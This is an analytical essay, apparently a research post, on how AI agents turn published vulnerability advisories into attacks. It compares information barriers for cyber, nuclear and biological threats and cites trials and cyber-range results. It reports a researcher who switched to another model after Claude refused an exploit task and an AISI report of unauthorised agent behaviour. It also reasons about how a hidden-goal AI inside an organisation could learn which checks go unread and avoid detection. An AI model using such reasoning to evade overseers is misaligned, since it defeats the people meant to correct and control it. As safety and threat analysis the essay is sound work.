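In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described an even shorter delay. In an account quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), he said that his website began receiving probes for the kind of flaw a patch addressed within about ten minutes of developers publicly sharing that patch for discussion. He took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code.

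The probes were attempts at path traversal, in which a request is meant to make a web server return files from outside the folder it should serve. Ordinary scanners routinely try this on websites. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of attacks, shows that decoy servers still regularly receive attempts to exploit flaws published in 2018 and 2019. Two of the most often targeted, in Fortinet and Citrix products, are path traversal flaws.

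If a website normally receives λ such probes an hour, at random times, the chance of at least one in any ten minutes is 1 − e^(−λ/6). At one probe a day, the chance is 0.7%, so a coincidence would be surprising. At one an hour it is 15%, and at six an hour 63%. The ten-minute figure is therefore only suggestive until someone compares it with the rate of probes in the server's logs from earlier days. It would also help to know whether the probes targeted the affected part of the website or were the generic requests that scanners send everywhere.

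Madhavapeddy also says, in a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This resembles the benchmark tests in which agents received only a flaw's type or title, though it was much less controlled. He knew the software well and already knew that there was a flaw to find, so his hints may have been better than an outsider's. He also doesn't seem to have run the agents without the hint for comparison. Still, his account suggests that an attacker who overhears a discussion of a flaw may not need to wait for the patch.

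Decoy servers provide better evidence that publication itself draws attacks. OpenEMR is a medical records program, and its developers estimate that it serves over 200 million patients. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of CVE records for it and then put deliberately vulnerable copies online in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks arrived the next day. By 27 November, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, aimed at eight OpenEMR flaws, six of them newly published. One attacker stole database credentials and planted test code in under four minutes.

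General scanning doesn't explain such specific attacks, but they don't require AI. Baines describes the attackers' tools as "purpose-built (or AI-built)", and a skilled person could have written them within a day. VulnCheck sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the timing it reports is much easier to check than Madhavapeddy's because the company knew when it published the records.

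### Britain's warning

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. In November 2026, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out an attack. Most of these programs were originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences.

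*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers only what a typical attacker could already get. But the agency still described an "uplift in capability". The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. Attackers could power them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

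These statements are compatible if capability includes what someone can do in a day with a given budget. Kang and Rohlf both thought the GPT-4 agent of 2024 added little to what an expert could do. The NCSC's account suggests that, two years later, speed and scale were enough to cause real harm. But that account is only partly about advisories. Its examples include forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which an agent can find on a badly run network without reading about any published flaw.

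### Measuring the time from disclosure to attack

The available statistics do not show whether these cases are typical, because their figures range from days to months. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long flaws take to reach CISA's smaller list of such flaws, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a later Rapid7 figure. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a finding from CrowdStrike, another security company.

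| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to CISA's list | Fell from 8.5 days to 5 | Rapid7 |
| Exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% | Pogorelec |
| Attacks with a public proof of concept that began within 48 hours of its release | 88% | Cornelißen |

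The medians of 80 days and 5 days can both be right because the lists are very different. VulnCheck's catalogue includes many flaws in small products such as WordPress plugins. In the first half of 2026, its decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

Most of the fall from 120 days to 80 must have come from flaws that attackers exploited more than a month after publication. Garrity also found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in comparable half-year groups from 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). That number should have risen if agents had been turning large numbers of advisories into attacks within hours.

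About 23% of the newly exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day their CVE record appeared, down from 29% in 2025. In most of those cases, the record probably came too late to help the attacker, though an earlier patch or discussion may have helped. Attacks that begin before publication also distort the average time to exploitation. A reader of Schneier's blog cites a mean of minus seven days, which is a poor measure of how quickly attackers read advisories.

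Garrity's data are good evidence that AI had not greatly increased early exploitation by mid-2026, but they end in June, before exploit_agent, the PaperCut campaign and the rise the NCSC reported.

### What the 1.4% figure means

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year. Cornelißen compares this with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching for most of the increase. But the share of flaws exploited was about 1.4%, the same as in the first half of the year.

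If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number they exploit grows as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. A hospital's risk depends on how many flaws in its own software attackers are exploiting, and the thousands of other flaws that nobody exploits do not reduce that risk.

Over a longer period, the share fell from 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity, to 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). But the number of exploited flaws rose. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, while the total for 2026 had reached 1,363 by mid-November, already 54% more.

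VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the November total uses the same method, the rate since then has been about 195 a month. Zero Day Clock, which draws on VulnCheck's catalogue and several others, lists only 674 for the first eight months. So either most of the increase came after August, which would fit the NCSC's warning, or the sources count differently. It would be a mistake to rely on the lower first-half figures without knowing which explanation is right.

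The percentage also compares two partly different sets of flaws. It divides the number that attackers were first seen exploiting in a period by the number published in that period. CyberScoop reports a more natural measure, also from VulnCheck, which is the share of flaws published in 2025 that attackers exploited. That was 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1%. Since 884 flaws joined the catalogue that year, roughly half of those must have been published earlier.

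The number of CVE records also depends on who files them. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other because many more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of records but not the number of attacks. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Linux began assigning numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and looking at software that nobody had examined closely before. A falling share may therefore mean only that people are recording more flaws that are obscure and less serious.

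Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help, or 1.3%. This figure does not measure how often attackers use AI, because it groups flaws by how researchers found them. An attacker could use an agent to exploit a flaw that a person found without AI help, and the attack would not count towards the 14.

### Why most published flaws go unused

Exploits have become easier to build, but the share of flaws that attackers use has not yet risen, which suggests that building the exploit was often not the main obstacle. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, concluded that "disclosure does not equal weaponization". Over the past year, published flaws rose by 105%, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in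 its October 2026 update, and attackers had exploited one of them at the time of release.

An attacker needs a worthwhile target that runs the vulnerable version and a way for the exploit to reach it. Flaws in public web servers are easy to reach from anywhere, but exploiting a browser flaw requires someone to open a malicious page, and many Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine. Content management systems, which run public websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data. It makes sense that exploit_agent also specialised in web applications.

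After getting in, the attacker has to avoid detection for long enough to steal something or cause damage. The NCSC found current AI frameworks easy to spot, but warned that future ones may be stealthier. Laboratory tests usually remove all these obstacles by giving the agent a reachable target that no one is monitoring. An exploit rate of 87% in such a test is therefore compatible with attackers using 1% or 2% of published flaws.

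Some exploitation also goes unseen. None of the OpenEMR flaws under attack in November appeared on CISA's list. If AI makes it worthwhile to attack less common software, most of the new attacks may target software that few people monitor.

More text about a flaw doesn't always help either. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now often appear when a serious flaw is announced. The most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers rejected an online project was that it contained no exploit code. An attacker's agent would have to sort through the same useless projects, although it could run the code to see what works.

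### What defenders do with the same text

Defenders can also give an advisory to an agent. In the PaperCut case, the security company Huntress was among those that built exploits with language models. Such exploits help defenders test their systems and recognise attacks. Open-source maintainers use AI to sort reports and write fixes. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than helping attackers exploit them.

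David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defence is not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes do more damage. A failed exploit usually costs the attacker a few dollars, while a patch that an agent installs without testing could cut off access to a hospital's records.

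Patching rules have become stricter. In June 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to base patching deadlines on four questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack could be fully automated, and how much control it would give the attacker. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to install the fix and must check whether someone has already broken in. The NCSC has told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record, as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession. Talos expects the wave to subside once AI has worked through the old code.

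The volume of reports is making fixes harder to manage. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said about three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes without one. The delay favours attackers, because an agent watching the code can read the fix immediately, while a company whose software inventory relies on CVE numbers may not learn for weeks that it needs to update.

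### Whether to publish less

The case for withholding information is strongest for exploit code. If most attacks with a public proof of concept begin within two days of its release, delaying the release should give users more time to patch. CrowdStrike's 88% doesn't quite prove this, because researchers may publish exploits mainly for flaws that attackers were about to use anyway. But most users can install a patch without seeing exploit code, so a delay does them little harm. The delay does make it harder for defenders to test whether a fix or a detection rule works.

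Withholding descriptions is harder to defend. An organisation facing hundreds of updates needs to know which to install first, and it can't answer CISA's four questions about a flaw that nobody has described. In open-source projects the repaired code is public anyway, so a vague advisory would mislead busy administrators more than it would hinder an agent that compares versions of the code, as Mythos Preview did with the Firefox patches.

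OCaml asks people to report serious flaws privately, and its security team may then impose an embargo. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that this works only if nobody leaks even a rough hint. Long embargoes also give other people time to find the same flaw. Willison (2026) gives the planned timeline for a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind WordPress and Drupal, which was discovered on 19 August and due for a public fix on 21 October. The researchers had used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker with similar models could have found it too during those nine weeks.

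Since 26 October 2026, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below the high level. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hopes that more people will help assess and fix these flaws if they can see them. But an attacker could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, or notice that the maintainers have underrated one.

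Madhavapeddy would rather shorten the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also reports. His proposals include developing security fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network provider blocks attack traffic to software that hasn't been updated yet. Private development would have hidden the OCaml patch until the release was ready, but a volunteer project loses outside reviewers when it works in private. Continuous releases avoid that drawback but help only users who install them. Neither private development nor continuous releases would do much to protect a medical device that can be updated only twice a year.

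## Which other dangers are limited by information

A public advisory about a software flaw can do a lot of harm because an AI agent reading it already has nearly everything else it needs for an attack. Text about nuclear weapons is much less dangerous, since the reader would still need plutonium. How far the advisory experiments apply to other dangers therefore depends on whether information is the main thing an attacker lacks.

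### Five conditions

In the security experiments, a short text could decide the outcome because five conditions held:

1. The skill was already there. Weaker models exploited nothing with the descriptions that GPT-4 used.
2. The missing fact was short and public. A sentence or two could point the agent to the flaw.
3. The work was digital. The agent only had to write commands.
4. Success was quick and easy to see. A program either crashes or doesn't.
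5. Failures were cheap. Each of the GPT-4 agent's attempts cost only a few dollars.

Advisories usually leave something out. An agent can fill the gap by trial and error because the work is digital, the results are clear and a failed attempt sets it back very little.

The cost of failure can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. After each failure, the target's owner notices with probability d and locks the attacker out. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, so its overall chance of success P is:

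P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P, which gives P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that the owner notices a failure (d) | Overall success if s is 5% | Overall success if s is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 50% | 10% | 57% |
| 100% | 5% | 40% |

If nobody notices failures, an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts will get in eventually, so even a vague advisory may be enough. The advisory has to be much better if the system's owner notices half of the failures. Being able to fail unnoticed also helps an agent that has no advisory, which is partly why the strongest models can now exploit flaws without one.

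All five conditions are matters of degree, and they come from a single field. People can also make up for a missing condition, for example by doing physical work that an agent can't. A danger that doesn't meet the conditions may still be serious, but it probably isn't limited by the lack of a short text.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only public sources. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records of this "Nth Country Experiment", reports that they finished a design after about three years. The laboratory later told them that their design would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

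The laboratory let the physicists communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment had no comparable control over what its agent read. But the physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks there. Nobody attempted the same task without the public literature, so the physicists' experiment can't show how much that literature contributed.

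The later team knew that a bomb could be built, which the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project had not been sure of. The team also had two decades of published work on nuclear physics, explosives and reactors.

They were also very good physicists. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The public sources were enough for people who already had the skill.

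Outsiders can't check how good the design was because the government removed most of the technical content from the report before releasing it. The Nuclear Museum therefore considers it unknown whether the physicists succeeded. Nobody built the device, so its manufacture is also untested.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case against relying on documents in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People learn it through practice and from one another. They argued that if weapons design stopped and the last designers died, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, because a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work even with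 all the documents.

The history of the atomic bomb supported their view. According to an article in The Independent about their research, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

Frank held a similar view, even though the experiment had succeeded. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment's success is compatible with his view, since the participants who worked from public facts already understood physics. They also stopped at a design on paper, before most of the engineering that had surprised Los Alamos.

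Materials are a more obvious barrier. The experiment's report called plutonium production the major expense. It estimated that the facilities would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, in 1960s prices, and would need a staff of several hundred. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis adds that a weapons program needs specialists in several fields, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. No text can substitute for these, and each failure sets the work back by months and risks discovery.

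Design information could still matter to a government that already had the material and the engineers, but for almost everyone else the design was never the main obstacle. Although the National Security Archive has appealed against some of the redactions, it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

### Biological weapons

The materials for biological weapons are much easier to obtain than plutonium, so the dispute is mostly about knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues that the knowledge barrier is high. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that intangible factors, such as how an organisation shares and manages expertise, held back small programmes as well as large ones. Her examples include the programmes of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

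Secrecy makes the problem worse. Her later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that a programme succeeds to the extent that it can create knowledge and pass it on. Its members therefore need to talk to one another and learn from mistakes, but the programme has to keep them apart to avoid detection. In an interview published by George Mason University in 2024, she said that AI did not remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise.

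Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to laboratory work that scientists have successfully described in writing. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged their guidance for producing a live virus to be accurate. In the version published by the research organisation RAND, they warn of a "false sense of security".

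The extremist's success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do difficult technical work. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making explosives is a different task from growing a virus. The conversations with the models test whether the instructions are accurate, but not whether a beginner could follow them. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information technology has partly eroded the tacit-knowledge barrier.

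### A trial with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory. The team, led by the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

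Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
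|---|---|---|
| Completing the three core tasks: assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completing the three core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completing the three core tasks: actual result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Growing cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Four of the 77 people who had the models completed the core tasks, compared with the roughly 31 expected if the models had helped as much as the researchers assumed. The models may have helped with growing cells. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

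So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with the models also got further through most procedures, even when they didn't finish.

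Both groups in the trial had internet access, so it measured what a model adds for someone who can already look things up. This makes the trial weaker evidence about the value of public text than it might seem.

The cell-growing result partly supports Brent and McKelvey. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People can therefore record some supposedly tacit knowledge and pass it to strangers, although demonstrations may convey it better than words.

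In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These were errors in on-screen work rather than manual work, so a better model might avoid them. The participants may also have used the models badly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice.

In a commentary for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors said the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But he thought such trials might underestimate what models can do once people have learned to use them. The trial covered only beginners, not experts who want help with something new, and it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a complete project.

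Models helped beginners much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners sometimes limited the results.

That could matter if machines take over more laboratory work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes biological workflows as increasingly automated. The forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Active Site trial, presents its assessment as preliminary. Automation would make more of the work digital, but cells would still take days to grow, so an agent would wait much longer for an experiment's result than for a program to crash.

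### Long intrusions into networks

Breaking into a company's network and taking control of it is digital work, but no advisory describes the whole process. The attacker has to learn how that network is set up and combine many steps, and an advisory may help with one of them.

People using chatbots were not very good at this kind of work in 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which access to AI gave participants no statistically significant advantage in hacking challenges. Almost nobody solved the harder ones, even with eight hours to work on them. When the researchers gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agents used newer models, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to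 removing the human user.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of this range in April 2026. A month later, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* covered a much better protected network.

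| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
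| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small gains in reliability make a large difference over many steps. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and the agent could not retry any of them, a 30% success rate would require 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% success rate would require 98.4%. Halving the error rate per step would therefore roughly double the success rate. However, ten attempts are too few to show that the May version really was twice as likely to succeed.

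The GPT-6.2 Astra result (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*) is harder to attribute to luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

The Zero Energy agents had to find their own information because AISI had planted no route through the network and told them only what to achieve. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents formed hypotheses, tested them, built tools, and combined what they learned from different systems. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

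An agent with enough skill can collect many small facts from the target itself, as long as the target keeps responding. This partly undermines the idea that a danger needs a compact missing fact. A sceptic can point out that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access as the newer models and failed every time, so their extra skill came from training.

The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI had intended. But real networks have configuration mistakes too, and most have more neglected old software than this one did.

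AISI also describes a test on an organisation's actual systems. One model, for less than £150, found five separate steps that an ordinary user could combine to reach other users' data. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as described in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, agents lost track of long attacks and couldn't recover from simple errors. The Zero Energy results show that this is out of date for networks without active defenders. If defenders are watching, a failed step could end the attack, and it is still largely unknown how well the newest models would do.

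### An AI system with aims of its own

The sceptic's argument matters most for a danger in which nobody gives the system a helpful text. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system working inside an organisation could spend months pursuing aims its operators don't share without anyone noticing. A sceptic can reply that a human employee needs months to learn how an office runs, and that a model with fixed weights would never build up this knowledge.

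Much of what such a system would have to learn appears in no handbook:

- which checks people make carefully and which they approve without reading;
- what each colleague would find odd, and whom they would tell;
- who really makes a decision, whatever the organisation chart says;
- how people interpreted the system's own earlier actions;
- which of these things have changed since it last looked.

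Nobody may have written these habits down, but many of them leave traces. Old messages show whose objections stop a project, and approval records show who usually signs without asking questions. A system that could search those records might draw conclusions that no employee has put into words. The Zero Energy agents did something similar with a network, though machines are more consistent than people.

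Storing the conclusions would be easy. A hundred words on each of 200 colleagues comes to 20,000 words, a fifth of the length of the Kalamang grammar book that Gemini 1.5 Flash could read at once in 2024. The system would need to combine existing skills with these notes, which is less demanding than acquiring a lasting skill.

Fan and colleagues' strongest model benefited more from notes about a single target than from notes shared across all targets. This is more worrying here than for hacking in general, because a system inside one organisation needs notes only about that organisation. Information can also persist outside the notes. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target machine.

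The harder problem is knowing whether the notes are right. An agent usually finds out at once when an exploit fails. But if it does something suspicious and nobody reacts, it may not know whether nobody noticed or someone has started to watch it. A wrong conclusion can then carry over to later sessions, as mistakes did in SkillsBench.

Mistakes could also expose the system. If it had a 1% chance each day of making such a mistake, it would have a 40% chance of lasting 90 days without being exposed. At 5% a day, that chance would fall to 1%. The system could reduce the risk by acting rarely, but it would then learn more slowly.

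Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secret weapons programmes may apply here too, although she was writing about people. A system that hides its aims can't ask a colleague whether its plan is sensible. Its notes are also a weakness, because operators may read, edit or delete them.

The evidence about months of work is thin. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has none that takes a human expert longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Three months of full-time work is about 480 hours, or 40 times as long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 40-fold increase would take about two years. AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast, and the newest models had already exceeded it. Hacking tasks also have clear goals, so progress on them may be poor evidence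 of how well models can judge what is going on in an office.

There is somewhat more evidence that systems can behave in ways their operators don't want. In August 2026, AISI reported a new kind of sustained, unauthorised behaviour in one of its cyber tests.

The sceptic is right that no single paragraph could help such a system as much as an advisory helped GPT-4. But slow, ambiguous feedback and mistakes with serious consequences are bigger obstacles than fixed weights, and a model that learned continually would face them too. Notes and search could supply many of the facts that a model with fixed weights lacks.

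### The threats compared

In the table, "thin" marks judgements that rest on little or indirect evidence.

| Threat | Skill already there | Missing fact short and public | Digital work | Quick, clear results | Cheap failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a published software flaw | Yes, in capable models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody is monitoring |
| Building a nuclear weapon | Only in trained specialists | No; much is public, but it fills a library | Design only | No | No |
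| Making a biological weapon | Partly; models do well on screen, but beginners struggle in the laboratory | No; some knowledge is public, but how much practice it requires is disputed (thin) | Planning only, though automation is increasing (thin) | No; many steps take days | Partly; practice is possible, but slow and risky (thin) |
| Taking over a company network | Yes, in the strongest models | No; the agent collects many facts as it goes | Yes | At most steps | Yes without active defenders; otherwise probably not (thin) |
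| An AI system pursuing its own aims for months | Partly (thin) | No; the facts are scattered or unrecorded | Mostly (thin) | No (thin) | No (thin) |
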